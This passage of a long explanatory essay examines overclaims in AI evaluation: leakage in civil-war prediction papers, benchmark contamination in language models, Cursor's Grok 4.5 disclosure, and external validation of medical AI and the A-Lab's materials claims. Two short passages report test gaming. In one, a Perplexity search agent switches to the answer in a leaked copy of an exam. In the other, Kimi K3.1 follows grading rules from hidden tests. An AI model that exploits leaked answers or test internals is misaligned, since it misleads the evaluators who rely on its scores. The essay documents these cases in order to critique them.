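so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Some papers reported well over 0.9.

Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed 124 search results to the 12 papers that focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. They found leakage in four, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex methods. If four errors were spread at random among 12 papers, the chance of their falling on exactly those four would be 1 in 495. Unless Kapoor and Narayanan checked those four papers more closely than the rest, the leaks very probably produced the advantage.

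Three of the four errors involved missing data. Statistics on poor countries have many gaps, and researchers often use software to fill them with plausible values (imputation). Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, wrongly reused a dataset with the gaps already filled. In the fourth paper, Kaufman and colleagues used variables that stood in for the outcome.

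Imputation can subtly leak outcomes into test data. Suppose a program is meant to predict war from a table of countries and years, and most rows lack a literacy rate. The imputation software fills each gap with a typical value from similar rows, and it treats rows as more similar if both had a war. Rows with a war might then get values near 43 per cent, and peaceful rows values near 71. The program could use an imputed value of 43 per cent in a test row to identify a war, because the value was itself derived from the fact that there was one.

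Logistic regression can use such a hint too, but it can only give literacy a single weight. A more flexible method can learn to look for the values the software tends to fill in. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected both kinds of method, but that the complex ones picked up false patterns more easily.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Kaufman, Muchlinski and Wang for quick and helpful responses to drafts, though this doesn't necessarily mean that those researchers agreed.

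Some papers without leaks had other weaknesses. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared methods. One of the nine, by Blair and Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95 per cent interval for that AUC at 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to show that the method outperformed the alternatives.

To prevent leaks, they propose a form with 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that their test data is separate from their training data, their clues are legitimate and their test cases are the right ones. They report that the form would have exposed the errors in all four papers, though they already knew about the errors when they tried it. Such a form may miss leaks that developers don't know about. Soofi S's developers believed that QA-base contained only training splits, so they would have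 sincerely answered that it contained no test questions.

### Searching for copies

Developers of language models usually search for leaked tests by looking for identical wording. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for strings of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a test. A question of 20 words contains

20 − 13 + 1 = 8

such strings, and all eight include the eighth to thirteenth words. Changing any one of those six words hides the question from the search.

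To find reworded copies, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish all its training data. The search had four steps:

1. They took a random 1 per cent of the text from Olmo 3's first stage of training and all the data from its later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.
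2. A program turned each passage, and each test question, into a long list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For each question, they took the 100 most similar passages from each of five training datasets.
4. A language model judged whether each passage was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. A stronger model rechecked the passages it had flagged.

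The similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way.

They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 75.9 per cent of problems from CodeForces, a site that runs programming contests. They then tried developers' published filters on the duplicates:

| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
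|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Everything they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The table makes the filters look worse than they are, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned their data with a similar filter and the search could find only the copies it had missed. The table shows that many reworded copies get through, but not what share of all copies a filter catches.

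The figure for MBPP also needs interpretation, because some of its problems are standard exercises for beginners, such as flattening a list of lists into a single list. Finding such exercises in the training data shows that MBPP cannot distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that has practised it, but it is little evidence of cheating.

The CodeForces figure is less certain than it looks because the judge had many chances to make a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of those that were not duplicates. The recheck should have lowered that rate. But even if only 1.4 per cent of wrong pairs got through, the chance of at least one false match among 100 passages would be

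1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

which is about the reported figure. The judge also missed up to 30 per cent of one type of real duplicate, so the true figure could be higher as well. When they counted only the closest match for each problem, 28.4 per cent had a duplicate, and that leaves far less room for false matches. MBPP does not have this problem, because the judge accepted about 40 per cent of the close matches it saw.

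### How much reworded copies help

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how such copies affect scores. They took 250 puzzles from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of them. Its accuracy rose from 66 to about 86 per cent on both halves. The model cannot have memorised answers to the half it had not seen, so it must have learned something about this type of puzzle. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", because its score on another set of detective stories did not improve. But Olmo 3 got only 28 per cent on those stories, and guessing would get about 24, so they may have been too hard for it.

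The results on MBPP were different. Training on exact copies of half the questions raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other, as one would expect from memorisation. Reworded copies raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on both halves, and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent. Training on this "contaminated" data seems to have taught the model some programming. Reworded copies hardly helped with logic puzzles.

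In a more realistic experiment, they mixed reworded copies into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, four copies of each question per 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. The copies still made up a large share of the training set, 5 per cent, whereas the search had found no copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's real data. With Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

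The search also found that Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the model's developers report scores. The developers have since fixed the error, and Spiesberger and colleagues thank them for responding gracefully to criticism.

### Getting the model to recite the test

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only look for traces of the test in what the model writes. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen by giving it the first part of each problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by a team at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, objects that the first part of a question may help a model guess the rest. The team instead looks for each question without giving the model any part of it.

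The team used base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after it answered. On HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved the given problem and went on to write the next four problems in the test, in order, with the official solutions. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble". The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the official answer exactly, except for spacing and capitals.

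The team tested four models on 20 benchmarks. It also recalculated each average with every leaked question marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
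| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. There is little doubt that it trained on several of these tests, but the Anti-Hack score exaggerates how much it gained, because it assumes that the model would have failed every question it can recite. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 per cent. But only 19.9 per cent of the questions had not leaked, so on those questions it was right

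17.21 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 86 per cent

of the time, compared with about 92 per cent on the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it got about 97 per cent of the remaining questions right, and on HumanEval it solved all six.

That comparison could err in the other direction, since ERNIE may also have trained on questions it did not recite. The true gain from the leak probably lies between the two estimates, and locating it more precisely would require new questions, like those in GSM1k.

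The matching rule can miss many leaks. HumanEval+ contains the same programming problems as HumanEval with different official solutions, and by this rule only 6.1 per cent of it had leaked to ERNIE. But a model that can recite nearly all of HumanEval has an unfair advantage on both. Models also memorise long solutions less easily than short answers, and later training on fresh text weakens what they have memorised. The team acknowledges that finding no match does not prove that the training data was clean.

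Occasionally a match has a cause other than a leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models produced matches on 12 to 15 per cent of it, which the team does not count as evidence of a leak.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers hidden tests for AI agents. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker had reported that in 23.3 per cent of attempts at Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated grading rules found only in the hidden tests as though they were in its instructions. Its predecessor never did this. When the team repeated the experiment, an automatic judge flagged such rules in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the older model.

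In one task, a model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When Schaeffer and Räuker asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the task does not mention. A model that knows choral music might guess the usual ranges, so this example is not conclusive. K3.1 also kept following a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it, which is stronger evidence of a leak.

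None of this shows how the tests got into the training data. Baidu or Moonshot may have made a mistake like the one behind Soofi S, or someone may have put the tests there on purpose, so these cases do not count as honest overclaims.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model with clean training data can still find a leaked test if it can search the web while answering. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three search agents from Perplexity. On about 3.4 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a Hugging Face page that appeared to be a copy of the exam with its answers. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then switched to the copy's answer when the two differed.

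Questions that an agent can find online might also be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The effect on the overall score is small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

That could reverse a very close ranking, but it explains little of what the agents gained from searching. Web access roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent on this exam. On GPQA, agents did no better on the questions they found copies of than on the others.

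The half-point estimate covers only Hugging Face, and the search for copies was crude. It flagged any address on the site containing the letters "hle", which would include one with the word "athletes", and it would miss every copy on a blog or in a research paper. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell, most visibly for the most thorough agent. Some of the later pages may have contained answers, but others may just have contained other useful information.

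The usual protections did not work well. Many benchmarks include a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Some people who reposted the exam had cut the code out. Users must request access to the official copy, but anyone who gets access can post an open copy elsewhere. Han and colleagues recommend blocking known sources, searching the agents' records for test questions and publishing those records, as they did with their own. They told Perplexity before publishing, and the company helped them fix technical errors during the experiments. The study also depended on Perplexity's filters, which let users block websites and set date limits.

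### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's own code

Developers sometimes report a leak themselves. In July 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's programming test, whose tasks come from real work sessions in the editor. Cursor wrote that the size of the advantage was unclear, left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, and removed the code from the data for future models.

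An old copy of the code in the training data could help a model even if it contains no answers to the tasks, much as an engineer who has worked at a company for years finds the right file faster than a new hire. This would be leakage but not contamination, because the model would not have seen the answers.

Cursor was inconsistent about whether to publish the score. Its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard listed Grok 4.5 at 66.7 per cent, with an asterisk and a note about the leak. That score was level with Anthropic's Opus 5 on a comparable setting. A chart caption on another Cursor page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, named CursorBench among the results shown.

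Readers can't accurately discount a score published with a warning if even the company doesn't know how much the leak affected it, although withholding the score invites speculation. The leak may also have lowered the model's measured cost. Grok 4.5 averaged $1.51 a task on the leaderboard, compared with $3.91 for Opus 5 at the same score. Much of that gap could come from lower prices, but a model trained on the code also has less of it to read.

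Caveats also tend to get lost. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports Elon Musk's August announcement that the next version, Grok 4.6, had taken first place with 70.8 per cent. The runner-up had 70.5, and Cursor warns that small differences may not mean anything. If Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 from scratch without the leaked code, the leak does not affect its score. If they built it on Grok 4.5, removing the code from later training would not undo the earlier training on it. New tasks are a better remedy, and Cursor introduced some in CursorBench 4.0, though tasks based on the same code could still favour a model trained on it.

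### Open developers get caught

Soofi S, Olmo 3 and the four papers on civil war all came under suspicion because their authors had published what they used. The chance that the public learns of a leak is

P(exposed) = P(leak) × P(someone finds it, given a leak)

and publishing the data raises the second factor. Suppose 10 of 100 open projects have a leak, and outsiders find eight. Among 100 secretive projects, 30 have a leak and outsiders find three. Anyone who counts scandals will conclude that the open projects are more than twice as careless, when they are three times as careful.

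Spiesberger and colleagues write that it would be unfair to assume Olmo's contamination is unusual, and that this assumption would discourage other developers from being open. The incentive to be open is already weak. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. For 93 per cent of the papers, the authors did not share it.

Checking whether a model can recite a test can expose some leaks without access to the training data, but the method used on ERNIE needs a base model, and many companies release only the finished product. Those companies can search their own data and publish what they find. Some do report problems with shared tests, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it called SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Admitting a leak that helped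 only its own model, as Cursor did, hurts a company more. Leaderboards could make such admissions less damaging by marking the score of every model with unpublished training data as unchecked, so that a model with a disclosed leak would not look worse than one that nobody can inspect.

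## Trials where the system is used

Developers usually test a system on data set aside from their own collection. A hospital's training and test X-rays, for example, come from the same machines and kinds of patient, and reflect the same doctors' habits of diagnosis. A rule that depends on any of these will work as well in the test as in training. *External validation* means testing a finished system on data from a place or time that its developers did not use, where such a rule may fail. Medicine has the best record of these tests.

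A system may score lower at a new hospital because it learned a shortcut, like the letter in the corner of the imaginary city hospital's films. But the patients may also be different, since a program that finds severe pneumonia will do worse where most cases are mild, as a doctor would. Or the new hospital may define the disease differently, so that the same answers get different scores. The shortcut is an artifact, but in the other two cases the original score may be sound for the developers' own hospital, and they overclaim only if they imply that it will hold elsewhere.

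### The Leeds program

In 1971 Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program that diagnosed sudden abdominal pain. It chose among seven diagnoses, including "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. For each diagnosis D and a patient's findings F, it used Bayes' rule:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) ÷ P(F)

Here P(D) is the share of patients who have D, and P(F | D) is how often patients with D have the findings F. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the team took these probabilities from the records of real patients. The program did significantly worse when it used doctors' estimates instead.

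In a careful trial lasting eleven months, the team entered into the program what the registrar, a mid-grade doctor, had recorded on first seeing each of 304 patients, and hid its answers from the doctors treating them. Surgery established the correct diagnosis in most cases. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8 per cent), and the most senior doctor on each case was right in 242 (79.6 per cent). The program's failures included ten patients it had no way to diagnose. Its main advantage was in recognising non-specific pain. The senior doctors mistakenly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with such pain, and the program did so in six.

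Danish doctors soon tried the program on patients in Copenhagen, and hospitals in many other countries followed. Hasman writes that it could perform well elsewhere, but only after a lot of extra work, such as training the clinicians. Doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, although the Leeds team had dropped the terms its own clinicians disagreed about. Hospitals also received different mixes of patients, depending on who referred them.

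The mix matters because of P(D). In the Leeds trial, 28 per cent of patients had appendicitis and 49 per cent had non-specific pain. Suppose some set of findings is four times as common with appendicitis as with non-specific pain. Leaving the other diagnoses aside, the chance that a Leeds patient with those findings has appendicitis is

(0.28 × 4) ÷ (0.28 × 4 + 0.49) ≈ 0.70

At an invented hospital that admits more mild cases, with 10 per cent appendicitis and 70 per cent non-specific pain, it is

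(0.10 × 4) ÷ (0.10 × 4 + 0.70) ≈ 0.36

A program that still used the Leeds figures would diagnose appendicitis in a patient who probably did not have it. Using local figures would fix this error, which would not come from a learned shortcut.

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried the program in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, and compared the results with those from before it was installed. Hasman reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45 to 65 per cent and that the rate of operations that found nothing halved. The 65 per cent measures the doctors' diagnoses with the program's help, whereas the 91.8 per cent from Leeds measures the program's own, so the gap between them does not show that the program became less accurate.

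It is less clear that the program caused the improvement. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, argued that the program was less accurate than clinicians, and that much of the improvement came from the structured forms doctors had to fill in and some from feedback on their results. Hasman also thinks the form by itself made doctors better. Comparing results before and after the program was introduced cannot separate these effects, but including a group of doctors who had only the forms could have.

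Like MYCIN, the program never came into wide use. Even the desktop version took five minutes per patient. The Leeds team had hardly overclaimed, since they had said only that such a program could help doctors in a small percentage of cases. Readers who expected 91.8 per cent accuracy at their own hospital went beyond what the team had claimed.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how badly a test on the developers' own data can mislead. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to find pneumonia, following the design of a well-known system called CheXNet, and measured it by AUC, the chance that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative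 one. The network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH got these results:

| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as on Mount Sinai's films alone, so the apparent drop in accuracy comes from the unusually high 0.931 on the mixed test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's films and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's, so the network could raise its score on that test a lot by identifying which hospital a film came from.

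The published counts show how much. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 films with pneumonia, a share of a = 0.915, and 27,881 of the 138,648 films without it, a share of b = 0.201. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai film the same high score and every NIH film the same low one. If ties count as half, then

AUC = ½ (1 + a − b) = ½ (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran this baseline on their test films and got 0.861 without using anything in the images. They had not thought of it at first, and added it after outsiders reviewed their analysis.

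A network can easily recognise which hospital a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained another one to do only that, and it was right on more than 99.9 per cent of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

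To find out whether the pneumonia network used this ability, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
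| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a film's hospital predicted its diagnosis in the training set, the better the network did on films from the training hospitals and the worse it did on films from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the training sets were designed to differ in nothing else. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its films showed pneumonia, but the improvement on films from the training hospitals is far too large to be chance.

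Differences between the hospitals had made this possible. Most of Mount Sinai's films came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films also used a broader definition of pneumonia than the other two sources did, counting a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

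These findings do not refute CheXNet. Its developers had reported results only on NIH films, so their network could not gain anything by telling the NIH from another hospital. It might have gained from recognising a department or a scanner, as Zech and colleagues found that a network could at Mount Sinai, but they did not show that CheXNet did. Developers who combine data from several hospitals can easily catch the inflation by scoring the network on each hospital separately. The scores of 0.805 and 0.733 would have given enough reason to suspect inflation, even without any films from Indiana.

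### COVID-19 scans

In 2020 many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, and often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negatives from another. This makes a equal 1 and b equal 0 in the formula above, so a program that recognises only which collection an X-ray came from gets a perfect AUC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee followed this recipe to see what such networks learn. Their 408 positive films came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative films came from the NIH. The network did very well on films held back from the same collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on films from Valencia, Spain.

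Maps showing which parts of a film influenced the network's answer, similar to those that exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the films, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues tested this by moving a marker from a positive film onto a negative one, the network gave higher odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

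They also considered whether the definition of a case explained the drop. Films in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas in Valencia a positive laboratory test was enough to count as a case, even if the lungs looked clear. But the drop remained when they counted only the Valencia films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Real differences between the patients are harder to rule out, and the Valencia cases might have been milder and so harder to detect. However, DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on the Valencia cases, and it did badly on the first collection. If the Valencia cases had only been harder, that network should have done well on the first collection.

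DeGrave and colleagues warn that a system can pass an external test while relying on a shortcut. In both collections, their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray, and either could be a clue to COVID-19. Zech and colleagues mention a clearer example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. A network that relies on the tube might score well at every hospital but miss a newly arrived patient who does not have one yet.

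DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks, so their results concern a common method rather than any particular published system. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) examined published systems in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used X-rays or CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course.

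| Stage of the review | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Relevant from the title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant after a full reading | 319 |
| Documented well enough to review in detail | 61 |
| Fit for clinical use | 0 |

Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their systems only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these used, by mistake, a test dataset that contained both of its training collections. This is a small but clear case of an honest overclaim. Other papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not, so a network could score well by recognising children.

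Roberts and colleagues judged the programs from the papers, without running them. Their count of zero means that no paper gave good enough evidence, and some programs may have worked better than their documentation suggested. Most of the 319 papers failed on documentation alone, for example because they did not explain how the authors had chosen the final version of the model.

### The Epic sepsis model

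Hospitals used a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a continually updated risk score. Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the program on nearly 40,000 stays at their hospital and published the results in 2021. They got an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The program raised an alert for 18 per cent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. When it raised an alert, the patient had sepsis 12 per cent of the time.

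Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic had identified cases from hospital bills, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

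The difference in timing also mattered because the program used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the program could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Antibiotic orders are a shortcut, like the tube in the collapsed lung, but this one would still work at another hospital because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for sepsis. The Michigan researchers exposed it by testing the predictions the program made before the doctors acted.

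Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. The threshold affects how many alerts there are and how many cases the program misses, but it doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the order in which the program ranks patients. This part of the reply therefore does not explain the AUC of 0.63.

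The company added that in real use the program would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that it caught only 7 per cent of sepsis patients in this way. These are probably the same result, because about 7 per cent of the stays involved sepsis, and 7 per cent of those is a little under 200 patients. The program gave around 7,000 alerts, so it found about one extra patient for every 40 alerts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check an alert.

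Some evidence favoured Epic. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* describes a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes when staff used the warnings. Such a trial is better evidence of usefulness than an AUC, because a program with mediocre accuracy can still help if it prompts somebody to look at a patient sooner.

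The program also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a study of nine hospitals reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. All three causes of a drop in performance therefore seem to have affected this product, and no single test could show how much each contributed.

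### A claim that held

Epic released a second version in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The study therefore cannot have prompted the project, though it may have influenced it. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

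Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The test was prospective, meaning it used the scores the program produced while patients were in the hospital. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the program caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted.

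| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUC matched or beat Epic's figures at three sites and fell just short at Michigan. The confirmation is more convincing because the researchers included Wong and Singh, who had exposed the first version's problems. The researchers also checked whether the program's scores still depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When they counted only scores from before the first sign of that suspicion, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

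The result is limited because all four health systems had adjusted the program to their own past patients. The test therefore used data from a new time more than from a new place, and does not show how the program would perform without the adjustment. The program's alerts may also have made it look more accurate by leading doctors to order more tests and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived.

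They also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores of such patients. At Michigan this removed 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases. The share of all cases that the program caught there was therefore

0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 0.42

or 42 per cent. A good AUC also leaves many false alarms when a disease is rare. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients who set off an alert did not have sepsis.

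The sites probably differed because their patients did. Sepsis that starts before someone reaches hospital seems easier to predict, and Emory and MetroHealth had more of it. A hospital also cannot simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the program would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of the cases, perhaps far fewer.

Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently alongside the second, on the same patients and with the same definition of sepsis. The first version did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Its best result was slightly better than Epic had originally claimed, so a team that tested it only at that site would have confirmed the claim. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

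## Review by specialists in the field of the claim

A hospital can score a program's sepsis predictions because it eventually learns which patients had sepsis. Claims of discovery have no such record to check against. If a company announces that its system has made a new material or proved a new theorem, someone has to examine the material or the proof and know what earlier researchers had made or proved. Usually only specialists can do both.

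### The A-Lab's new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. An algorithm decides from the measurement whether the robots have made the intended compound and changes the recipe if they have not. The group reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, or 43 with some human help.

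The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds known only from computer predictions. The group chose compounds marked "theoretical", meaning they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 entries.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, seven chemists from Princeton University and University College London (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the X-ray data for all 43 products. They concluded that none was new, because most were misidentified and the rest were already known.

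The main fault concerned how atoms are arranged. Atoms in a crystal occupy sites in a repeating pattern. If a compound contains two similar metals, they may alternate regularly (an ordered structure), or each site may hold either metal at random (a disordered one). Disorder is common. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium share the same sites. But modeling disorder takes a lot of computation, and the Materials Project contained no disordered compounds. It could therefore lack a well-known disordered compound and list as a prediction an ordered version that nobody had made.

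Robots that mix and heat the right ingredients will often make the known, disordered compound. The A-Lab's software compared the X-ray pattern with the one predicted for the ordered compound, found a tolerable match and recorded a success. Leeman and colleagues think this probably explains two-thirds of the claimed materials.

X-rays can often tell the two arrangements apart. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a row of peaks. If metals A and B alternate, the pattern repeats every two sites instead of every one, and this adds extra peaks. In a simplified crystal containing only these two metals, the strength of an extra peak relative to a main one is roughly

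((f_A − f_B) ÷ (f_A + f_B))²

where f is how strongly an atom scatters X-rays, which depends on its number of electrons. For magnesium (12 electrons) and iron (26), the ratio is about 0.14. Those extra peaks should be easy to see, and if they are missing, the metals are not ordered. For chromium (24) and iron the ratio is 0.0016, which is too weak to see in an ordinary measurement. X-rays then cannot show which arrangement the robots made, and anyone who claims the ordered one needs evidence from another method.

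Leeman and colleagues found other errors too. Some patterns fitted a mixture of known compounds better than the predicted new one, and some fits were very poor. They warn against looking only for confirmation, which here means checking whether a new material could explain the pattern but not whether known compounds, in effect the baseline, could as well. Checking both matters more because ordered structures tend to be less symmetrical, which gives them more numbers to adjust, so they can fit better whether or not they are real.

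Three of the compounds were not new, because other chemists had reported them before the A-Lab paper appeared. But those reports were too recent to be in the copy of the ICSD used for the predictions, so the three compounds are some evidence that the predictions can be right.

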